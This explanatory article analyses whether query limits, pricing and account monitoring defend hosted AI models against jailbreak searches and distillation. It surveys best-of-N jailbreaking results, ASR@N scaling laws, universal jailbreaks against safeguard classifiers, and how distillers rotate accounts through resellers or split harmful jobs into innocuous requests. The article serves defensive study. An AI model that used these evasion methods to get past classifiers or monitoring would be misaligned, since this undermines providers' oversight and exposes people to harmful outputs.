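# Query budgets as a defense against search-based jailbreaks and model distillation

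## What a query limit is and what attackers use queries for

Developers of the most capable AI models usually run the models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A query is one request from a customer and the model's answer to it. Most customers use queries to get work done, but some use them to attack the model. Two kinds of attack require many queries. In a jailbreak search, the attacker tries different inputs until the model gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. A provider can try to defend against both by limiting how many queries a customer can make, charging for each query, or closing accounts. An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can make before a limit, the price or a ban stops them.

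### Black-box access and safeguards

Security researchers say a customer has black-box access when they can choose a model's input and read its output but cannot inspect its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *query access*. Its glossary describes this as an attacker's ability to send queries to a trained model and "obtain predictions or generations", wording that comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). A customer can type queries into a chat app or use a program to send thousands a day through an application programming interface (API).

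Developers protect such a model partly through safety training, which changes the weights so that the model tends to decline harmful requests. Many also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the company's first classifiers added. Those classifiers also raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Testers made 198,000 attempts against it and found one high-risk vulnerability.

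How much a query limit achieves depends heavily on these numbers. A cap of a hundred queries hardly troubles an attacker whose every try has an 86% chance of success, while one who faces odds anywhere near one in 198,000 will almost certainly run out first. (The two figures come from different tests with different attacks, so they mark out a range and do not measure an improvement.)

A classifier also produces flags, which are records that it judged a query suspicious. A flag need not lead to a refusal. For example, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, pass many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Whatever answer the customer gets, the provider can keep the flag and count the flags on each account.

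### Searching for a jailbreak

Nearly all queries in a jailbreak search fail. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, which is two tries at 50% and a thousand at 0.1%. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker sends randomly varied versions of a request until one succeeds. In a guided search, the attacker uses earlier answers to choose what to try next, so even a refusal can be informative.

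One successful jailbreak is enough to get one harmful answer, but a serious attempt to do harm may need many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models misuse as a long effort in which a user's probability of success rises over time, and simulates what happens when somebody releases a working jailbreak while users are partway through. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different harmful requests. Someone who finds one only has to search once, and then needs roughly one query per harmful answer. A tight query budget can make the search harder, but it does much less against a universal jailbreak that has already been found. Participants in a public bug bounty found one against Anthropic's first classifiers, but no tester had found one against the newer version when Anthropic published its results.

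Researchers measure the effect of repeated tries with the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N: the share of harmful requests that the model answers at least once in N tries each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Suppose there are *K* harmful requests, and let *s* with the subscripts *i*, *j* equal 1 if a judge (usually another model) rates try *j* on request *i* as a successful jailbreak, and 0 otherwise. Then

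$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,N})\right]$$

The maximum is 1 as soon as any of the N tries succeeds, so further successes on the same request add nothing. An invented example with three requests and five tries each:

| Harmful request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 | Answered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
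| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Counting only the first try gives an ASR@1 of one in three, or 33%. Averaging over all fifteen tries gives 4/15, or 27%, a steadier estimate of the same quantity. ASR@5 is two in three, or 67%. An attacker who moved on after each success would have used nine queries: three on A, one on B and five failed queries on C.

An attack with a lower ASR@1 can still be the more dangerous one. Feng and colleagues compared two methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower ASR@1 had the higher success rate by the fifteenth try. A provider setting a query limit therefore needs to know ASR@N at the N its limit would allow.

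### Copying a model

Distillation began as a way to make small models out of large ones. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", traditionally on the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs. As *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains, the word now also covers training on ordinary prompts and answers, or on reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer. It also covers using the teacher as a judge, where the teacher grades the student's attempts at a task and the grades are used to train the student.

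A distiller needs many useful answers. One campaign against Claude involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a distiller needs *M* useful answers and a fraction *u* of its queries yields one, it must send *M*/*u* queries. A safeguard that spoiled nine answers in ten would make the campaign ten times as long. The same safeguard would only modestly hinder a jailbreak search, where a success rate of one in ten is good.

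The queries also look different. A jailbreak search seeks forbidden material, so a classifier can flag almost any attempt it recognizes, whereas a distiller can ask for data analysis or code. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

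Writers often use "model extraction" to cover both exact extraction and imitation. Exact extraction recovers the model's parameters (its weights). For a very simple model, this is school algebra. If the output is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus a constant, *d* + 1 well-chosen queries give *d* + 1 equations, and the attacker can solve for every parameter. A large language model has billions of weights in nonlinear layers, and its interface typically returns only text, so no comparable shortcut yields the whole model. Distillers use imitation, which produces a different set of weights that behaves similarly on the tasks they care about. Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "model theft" because the teacher model remains a black box to distillers throughout.

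Distillation can be legitimate, as when developers distill their own models to sell smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when the teacher's developer has not permitted it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves the phrase "distillation attacks" for covert, large-scale campaigns of unauthorized distillation, which often use networks of fraudulent accounts. Smaller-scale copying seems to be common. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

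A provider may be unable to tell permitted use from illicit use, because the difference depends on what the customer later does with the answers. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without permission. It also reports that an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation, although it trained no models. The poster guessed that the company's automated benchmark tests had prompted the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story, but such a mistake is plausible because benchmarking, like distillation, involves sending many similar prompts and storing the answers.

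### What a provider can limit

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and blocks further requests once an account reaches any of these limits. Google also limits what some Gemini API customers can spend in any ten minutes, to $10 in the lowest paid tier and $200 above that tier. Rate limits like these slow an attack but don't end it, because the allowance renews. A monthly spending cap can block an account for longer. When an Anthropic customer reaches the cap, service pauses until the first of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit.

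Per-token pricing discourages queries by charging for each one. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Flat subscriptions discourage queries less, since an extra query costs the subscriber nothing until they reach a usage cap. The Decoder's *Google reveals Gemini AI pricing and usage limits* gives an older example of such caps, in which Google allowed free users of Gemini 2.5 Pro five requests a day and subscribers 100 or 500, depending on the plan.

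Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers for API customers: Start, Build and Scale. The table below shows what each tier allows for a query of 500 input and 1,000 output tokens, which costs 4.4 cents on Fable 5.2. It assumes that Fable 5.2 has the limits Anthropic lists for its Fable 5 models, and that the three sets of limits, from lowest to highest, apply to Start, Build and Scale respectively.

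| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Queries before the cap | Time to reach the cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 100,000 | about 11,400 | just under 2 hours |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | about 22,700 | about 1¼ hours |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | about 4.5 million | about 4 days |

The monthly cap therefore restricts anyone who needs a great many queries long before the per-minute limit does. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its defense against fraud and abuse. The standard limits are generous because legitimate use is heavy. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper copies that each work on part of a task. A limit low enough to hinder every attacker would also stop customers who use the model this way.

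All these limits apply to an organization's account or to a project within it, regardless of how many people use it. One account may serve thousands of users of an app, and OpenAI advises developers of such apps to set their own caps on individual users. A more serious problem is that one attacker may hold many accounts. Providers respond with identity checks. Anthropic, for example, has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters most commonly use to set up accounts.

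Monitoring lets a provider judge what queries are for, which a fixed cap cannot do. In account-level monitoring, the provider examines an account's queries together, which requires keeping records. Anthropic, for example, stores Fable traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. In cross-account monitoring, the provider links accounts that appear to belong to one operation, such as those that share a payment method or send coordinated traffic. If the evidence is strong enough, the provider can ban the accounts.

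### What an attacker pays

An attack takes money, time and accounts and risks detection, and an attacker can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another. A million of the 4.4-cent queries cost $44,000 however the attacker spreads them across accounts and time. Under its monthly cap, one Start account would need 88 months to send them all, while 88 such accounts could finish in about two hours. The cap therefore means that an attacker who is short of time needs more accounts.

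What the attack costs in money then depends on how long each account lasts. Let *Q* be the number of queries, *c* the price of one, *a* the cost of a fresh account, and *B* the number of queries an account makes before a cap or a ban stops it. The total is roughly

$$Qc + \frac{Q}{B}\,a$$

Suppose an account costs $50. If it lasts for the full 11,400 queries of a Start month, replacing accounts adds about a tenth to the bill. If monitoring leads to a ban after 100 queries, the account adds 50 cents to the cost of each query, more than eleven times the query's price. Identity checks raise *a* and good detection lowers *B*, and each increases the effect of the other.

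Building up an account takes time as well as money. Google moves a customer to its second paid tier only after $100 of payments and three days, and to the third only after $1,000 and thirty days. A banned customer loses that history along with the account.

Detection can also expose the people involved. Anthropic traced accounts in one campaign to specific researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Sokhansanj argues that breaking a provider's terms of service generally does not create liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that using false accounts to get around a cutoff could. An established company has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous individual, so the same chance of detection will deter the company more.

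### Models that anyone can download

None of this protects a model whose weights can be downloaded. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware has no account to lose and pays for electricity instead of tokens, and the developer can't count or monitor their queries. The user can also leave out the safeguard classifier and train the model further until little of its safety training remains. Query limits on closed models therefore help against misuse only as long as no downloadable model has the same dangerous capability.

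Distillation can shorten that period. Anthropic warns that if a distiller releases its model openly, the copied capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. It is unsettled how much distillation adds to the danger. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate this and check whether existing open-weight models would give an attacker the same help.

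## Three views on whether query limits work

When a model is available only through an API, people disagree about how much a query budget achieves. Some expect limits and prices to deter attackers, because an attacker must buy many queries and gains less from the later ones. Others expect attackers to get around any limit by opening new accounts, wasting fewer queries or switching to another model. Still others think defenders should focus less on the total number of queries and more on how many are flagged and which accounts are linked. Few people hold only one of these views, and Anthropic has provided arguments for all three.

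### Limits and prices deter attackers

Suppose a success is worth *V* to an attacker, the next try has probability *p* of succeeding, and it costs *c* in money, time and accounts. The try is worth making if

$$pV > c$$

A price per query can make attackers and distillers stop partway because their expected returns fall as they continue. Someone whose first thousand tries at one request have all failed has reason to think that the model defends that request well, and should lower their estimate of *p*. A distiller can expect to gain less from each query as new answers increasingly repeat what the student has already learned. Eventually the next query is not worth its price, and a higher price makes this happen sooner. If *p* never changed, a price would deter an attacker either at once or not at all, since anyone who found the first try worthwhile would find the thousandth worthwhile too.

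In an invented example, a harmful answer is worth $1,000 to an attacker who pays 4.4 cents a query. The attacker should give up once they think each query has less than about a one in 23,000 chance of success. If the provider bans them after every hundred queries and a new account costs $50, each query costs 54.4 cents, and they should give up at about one in 1,800. An attacker with $1 million to gain would keep going in both cases until the odds were a thousand times worse. Raising the cost of queries therefore works best against people who have little to gain.

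Some researchers try to raise *c* for attackers while keeping it low for everyone else. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose making users complete a computation before they see each answer, with more computation required as their queries reveal more about the model. They argue that the alternatives either degrade answers for legitimate users or, like watermarks, help only once a copy exists. They also considered attackers who know about the scheme. These attackers can reduce the computation by sending queries that reveal less, but then they learn less about the model. The scheme was built for models that return a label for each input, and it is much easier to measure how much a label reveals than how much pages of text reveal.

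*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) applies similar economic reasoning to websites that AI agents visit in bulk. The site gives each agent a problem that takes little compute to generate and check but a lot to solve, so that large-scale abuse is no longer profitable.

Distillers can run short of prompts as well as money. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) give a distiller separate budgets for queries and distinct prompts. They argue that prompts that draw out useful answers are hard to produce at scale, so an attacker can't simply get more. A distiller with queries left but no new prompts has to reuse old ones. That can still help, for instance by replacing a wrong answer, but it doesn't broaden what the student model learns.

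Anthropic holds the deterrence view in part. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a news story about the company's October post on distillation, reports that Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning and charges for requests that its safeguards block. These measures back up classifiers that catch extraction attempts and restrictions on who can use reasoning traces. Anthropic also said that distillers are paying customers and that turning them away had cost it meaningful revenue. Ordinary prices had evidently not deterred them, so the case for deterrence depends on making an attack cost more than ordinary use.

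A query limit can be worthwhile even if it stops only some attackers, since a limit that a government laboratory can get past may still stop an amateur. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, built an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the attack took them months to develop. They point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may have smaller query budgets and less time.

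This case draws on several sources, none of which makes all of it. Dziedzic and colleagues write about copying, and the measures in Anthropic's October post target distillers. Extending the argument to jailbreak searches relies on the fact that both attacks take many tries.

### Attackers get around limits

The technology analyst Ben Thompson puts this view most bluntly in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he describes distillation as "literally just querying the API" and says that stopping it is "nearly impossible". He argues that the US should stop trying to prevent distillation, at least among its own companies, and should outlaw terms of service that forbid it.

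The companies' own reports support part of this. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that distillers reach Claude through proxy resellers whose networks have no single point of failure: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was using disguised methods and third-party services to hide where its queries came from. If a new account costs almost nothing, an attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. Anthropic had some reason to stress how hard the problem is, since the same post called for help from governments, but it was also admitting that its bans had not been enough.

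Skilled attackers may not need many queries. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who already has data from the model's field needs fewer queries to copy it. Libon and colleagues treat everything a distiller does after receiving an answer as free, because it happens on the distiller's own computers. A distiller can discard bad answers and clean up the rest without sending another query, and save queries for the most informative prompts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes training data from the best models as a relatively efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, which suggests that a fairly small set of answers could be valuable.

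In jailbreaking, human insight can replace a good deal of searching. Davies and colleagues used their automated search only against the classifiers, and got past the model's own safety training with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. They ran the search on a single harmful question, but the result also worked on questions that weren't used in the search, so anyone who had it could skip the search.

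Finally, attackers can avoid query limits by switching to another model. According to 许, Anthropic warned in October that attackers will turn to less protected models unless other developers and platforms build defenses too. For some purposes, open models are already good enough to learn from. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He also doubts that legal penalties would stop Chinese companies from abusing American APIs, since Chinese developers of image and video models have taken copyright risks that no US company would. Still, he doesn't think defense is hopeless. He wants US companies to be able to sell access without leaking their technology, and asks them to explain why they find this so hard.

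Some writers go further and say that cutting distillers off would achieve little even if it worked. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a cutoff to set some developers back temporarily. Independent developers would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. US security agencies disagree and describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

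If distillation is merely a convenience for a company, *V* is small and a modest extra cost might persuade the company to drop it, but the provider would gain little from stopping it. If distillation is the core of the company's strategy, stopping it matters much more, but the company will also pay much more to continue.

Thompson's "nearly impossible" looks too strong for distillation in general. Three months later, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defenses had removed most of what distillers were harvesting from Claude. But several of those defenses protect Claude's reasoning, and the result doesn't show how much the query limits contributed. It also doesn't bear on jailbreak searches, which Thompson, Lambert and Xu were not discussing.

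### The total is the wrong thing to count

Davies and colleagues built a search that relies only on whether the classifier flags each query. It needs a great many queries, but programs can send them quickly and cheaply, so the cost would not deter a serious attacker. The number of flags makes the search detectable, because a busy software company might send just as many queries and have hardly any flagged. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend "batch-level monitoring", in which the provider judges many interactions together. They borrow a principle from ordinary cybersecurity, which is to accept that defenses will sometimes fail on a single interaction and design the whole system to withstand those failures.

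The number of flags on an account has to be compared with its total number of queries. If a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a legitimate customer who sends 100,000 queries will collect about a hundred flags. An attacker with half their queries flagged will collect as many in 200 queries, at a rate 500 times higher.

Davies and colleagues did not test their recommendation. They ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they think the companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags. That does not establish how many accounts an attacker would then have needed.

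Distillation queries mostly look harmless and are rarely flagged, so defenders look for links between them. The signs Anthropic described in February are very high volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. These signs may be visible only across many accounts. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) argues that distillation inherently involves many accounts because it has to cover a wide range of subjects. One of these accounts can look much like that of a diligent person teaching themselves, and no single sign is conclusive.

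The US agencies recommend this approach in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. They advise AI companies to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behavior, and to correlate activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Some of the warning signs they list are based on usage volume, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with usage out of proportion to what the customer pays. These signs compare usage with what one would expect from that kind of account.

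Anthropic already treats new and older API accounts differently. According to its *Preserved thinking*, it stopped new accounts from editing the conversation around Claude's reasoning before it applied the rule to older accounts on its latest models, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse in new accounts.

A query total can also miss misuse that takes few queries. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers who split a harmful job into requests that each look plausible. It cites a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. The paper's own defense tracks users across sessions, though the paper concedes that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts. But rotation takes effort, and each new account gives the provider another chance to notice an unusual pattern. This is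 the best reply to the view that replacing accounts defeats every limit.

Monitoring takes time, however. *Inference-Layer Security* holds that a provider can identify distillation reliably only after collecting many days of history. If a distiller has *k* accounts, each allowed *r* queries a day, and the provider needs *T* days to recognize them, the distiller can collect up to *krT* answers. Rate limits lower *r*, so they matter even to someone who thinks detection is the main defense.

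This view also combines arguments from different sources. Davies and colleagues make the argument about flags, which concerns jailbreak searches, and the agencies make the one about linked accounts, which concerns distillation.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that researchers can measure or at least estimate:

- How quickly do returns fall as an attacker keeps trying? Deterrence works best where the early tries bring most of the gain and the later ones bring little.
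- How many queries does a good jailbreak search need, and how many does a useful copy need? If an attack fits within an ordinary customer's allowance, no limit that customers would accept can prevent it.
- What does a replacement account cost, and how many queries does it make before the provider closes it?
- Can a provider recognize an attack before it has succeeded, without banning many legitimate customers who behave in similar ways? Counting flags and linking accounts both depend on this.
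- How much do charges and bans add to the attacker's bill, compared with what the attack is worth to them?
- Can a provider make each answer less useful for copying, so that a distiller runs into the limits sooner?
- How good is the attacker's next-best model, whether an open one or one with weaker protection?

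## How success grows when an attacker keeps resampling

Whether a query limit deters an attacker depends partly on how much each further try adds. The simplest case is one harmful request with a fixed chance *p* of success per try. An attacker who sends it N times fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

For *p* = 0.01, this gives a 1% chance of success after one try, about 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. A cap of ten tries would hold the attacker to roughly a 10% chance, while a cap of 400 would barely limit them. Requests differ enormously in difficulty, so a provider can't just measure *p* for one request and set the cap for all of them well below 1/*p*. Success across a set of requests also grows much more slowly than the formula suggests.

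### The original best-of-N experiments

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to eight text models up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the letters each time. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers manually checked those it marked as harmful. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

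After 10,000 tries, the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once with the wording unchanged had worked for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about how the success rate grows with the number of tries.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, most of the gain came early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41% of the requests at least once within 100 tries, and the next 9,900 tries added 37 percentage points. GPT-4o answered half the requests at least once within 100 tries, and the run cost $9. For the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the successes came within the first 100 tries.

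The method exploits the randomness of a model's answers, which vary between tries even when the input stays the same. Altering the input adds more variation. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered tries broke 24% of requests, 3.5 times as many as 500 repeats of the original wording. This randomness also makes successes unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15% of the time. An attacker who breaks one request this way has to start again for the next.

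An attacker can also raise the chance that each try succeeds. Combining best-of-N with another published jailbreak cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. A query limit that seems low enough to stop best-of-N alone may therefore be too high to stop a combined attack.

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of their curves:

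$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, imply that *b* is about 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halve −log(ASR). If this trend continued, the attack would succeed about 88% of the time at 100,000 tries and would need about three million tries to reach 95%. The researchers tested shorter extrapolations by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the final result. Their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models that were jailbroken most often.

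Reasoning models were somewhat more resistant. In the comments on a forum post announcing the work, also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a team member reported a success rate of 69.2% on OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 tries, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o-mini. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) added o1 to the list of models the team had broken.

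### Why unequal requests produce a power law

For any single request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, because each try multiplies it by 1 − *p*. A power law shrinks far more slowly, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the two are compatible. They reanalyzed the data from the best-of-N experiments and confirmed that each request follows its own exponential curve, while the power law appears only in the average across requests.

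After N tries, an attacker has probably broken the requests whose chance of success per try, *p*, is well above 1/N, and probably not those whose *p* is well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with *p* below 1/N, which means below 1% after 100 tries and below 0.01% after 10,000. How fast the attacker progresses depends on how the values of *p* are distributed near zero.

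The mathematics takes one line. Suppose that near zero the density of requests with chance *p* is *Cp*^(*b*−1), for some constants *C* and *b*. For large N, (1 − *p*)^N is close to e^(−*p*N), and only small values of *p* matter, so the average unbroken share is

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-pN}\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When ASR is near 1, −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR are almost equal, so this is the formula that Hughes and colleagues had fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

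Their account explains why Llama 3 8B, an exception in the data, was jailbroken faster than any power law would allow. All 159 requests had succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard requests remained to slow the average down.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the chances *p* across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to *p*^(α−1)(1 − *p*)^(β−1). A smaller α puts more requests near zero. The unbroken share is the average of (1 − *p*)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^N simply raises β by N, which gives an exact answer:

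$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

For large N, the ratio Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) approaches N^(−α), so

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The table shows the results for α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation and did not measure on a particular model. The last column shows the results if every request had the same chance of success, the average of 9.1% per try.

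| Tries per request | ASR@N | Requests unbroken | ASR@N if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 26% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 4% | almost 100% |

At large N, a cap ten times lower leaves about 2.5 times as many requests unbroken, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Cutting the cap from 10,000 tries to 1,000 protects a further 6% or so of requests, and cutting it again to 100 protects another 16%. The last few requests cost an attacker the most. On these values it takes about 1,200 tries per request to break 90% of them, 6,600 to break 95%, and 370,000 to break 99%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly with N when α is small. Their formula implies the reverse.)

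To use the method, a tester sends each request a modest number of times, *n*, and estimates α from how the successes are distributed. The version that worked best then extends the curve from the measured ASR@*n*:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, using the same 159 requests as the original experiments. From 100 tries per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 tries never will. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. A provider could use SABER to estimate how many requests would succeed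 under a limit of 1,000 tries by running only 100 tries on each.

Under the same model, a rational attacker should give up once the next query costs more than its expected return. After N failures on one request, the expected chance of success on the next try is α/(α + β + N). With the values in the table, this chance falls from 9% at the start to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The hypothetical attacker from earlier, who values a harmful answer at $1,000 and pays 4.4 cents a query, should stop after about 9,100 failures, when only 4% of requests would still be unbroken. If bans raise the cost to 54.4 cents a query, the attacker should stop after about 730 failures, with 12% unbroken. This twelvefold increase in cost nearly triples the share of requests that remain unbroken, but the attacker would still break most of them.

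### Disputes over the hardest requests

How success grows with resampling depends on how many requests have a chance of success very close to zero on each attempt, and these chances are the hardest to measure. Three groups of researchers challenged the simple power law in 2026, and their accounts have different implications for a provider choosing a query cap.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the law itself. They added specially optimized text to each request and found that the unbroken share could fall as

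$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The power law dominates while N is small compared with 1/μ, and the exponential takes over later. This crossover occurs if even the best-defended request retains some minimum chance of success on each try. If that minimum were 0.1%, a cap of 100 tries would stop an attacker nine times in ten on the hardest request, while a cap of 10,000 would stop almost nobody. The crossover appeared on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, but on a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

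*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) explains such crossovers differently. Once an attacker has broken nearly every request in a test set, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest one, and the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts, as it does for any single request. Biroli drew random subsets from 400 test requests and found that the exponential phase started later in larger subsets, as one would expect if it came from the size of the test set. Biroli did not test the optimized attacks used by Halder and colleagues, so this does not refute their result. However, it makes an exponential ending on a benchmark weak evidence that every possible request has a minimum chance of success.

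Biroli also argues that there is no clean power law before the crossover, and models each request's chance *p* as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In this model, extremely hard requests are rarer than under the Beta distribution, and the exponent rises as the attacker keeps trying. In Biroli's measurements it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. At an exponent of 2, a cap ten times lower leaves a hundred times as many requests unbroken, although the unbroken share is very small by then.

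The log-normal model did better in a direct comparison. Biroli fitted both it and SABER's Beta distribution to at most 100 altered versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal prediction was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta prediction by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The language models tested had only 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments altered the input inside the model, which an API customer cannot do, though the structure also held for changes to the letters of a request. The choice between the two distributions may matter little for a forecast from 100 tries to 1,000, but it matters more for a provider forecasting to 100,000.

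Another possibility is that some requests never break. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, sent 100 harmful requests 100 times each to open-weight models protected by SAGE, a defense that tells the model to check a request for harm before answering it. With random changes to the letters, SAGE held on at least 97 of the 100 requests on every model. The researchers then disguised each request as a programming task and resent it:

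| Model, protected by SAGE | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 27.9% | 67% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 12.8% | 22% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 9.9% | 22% | 78% |
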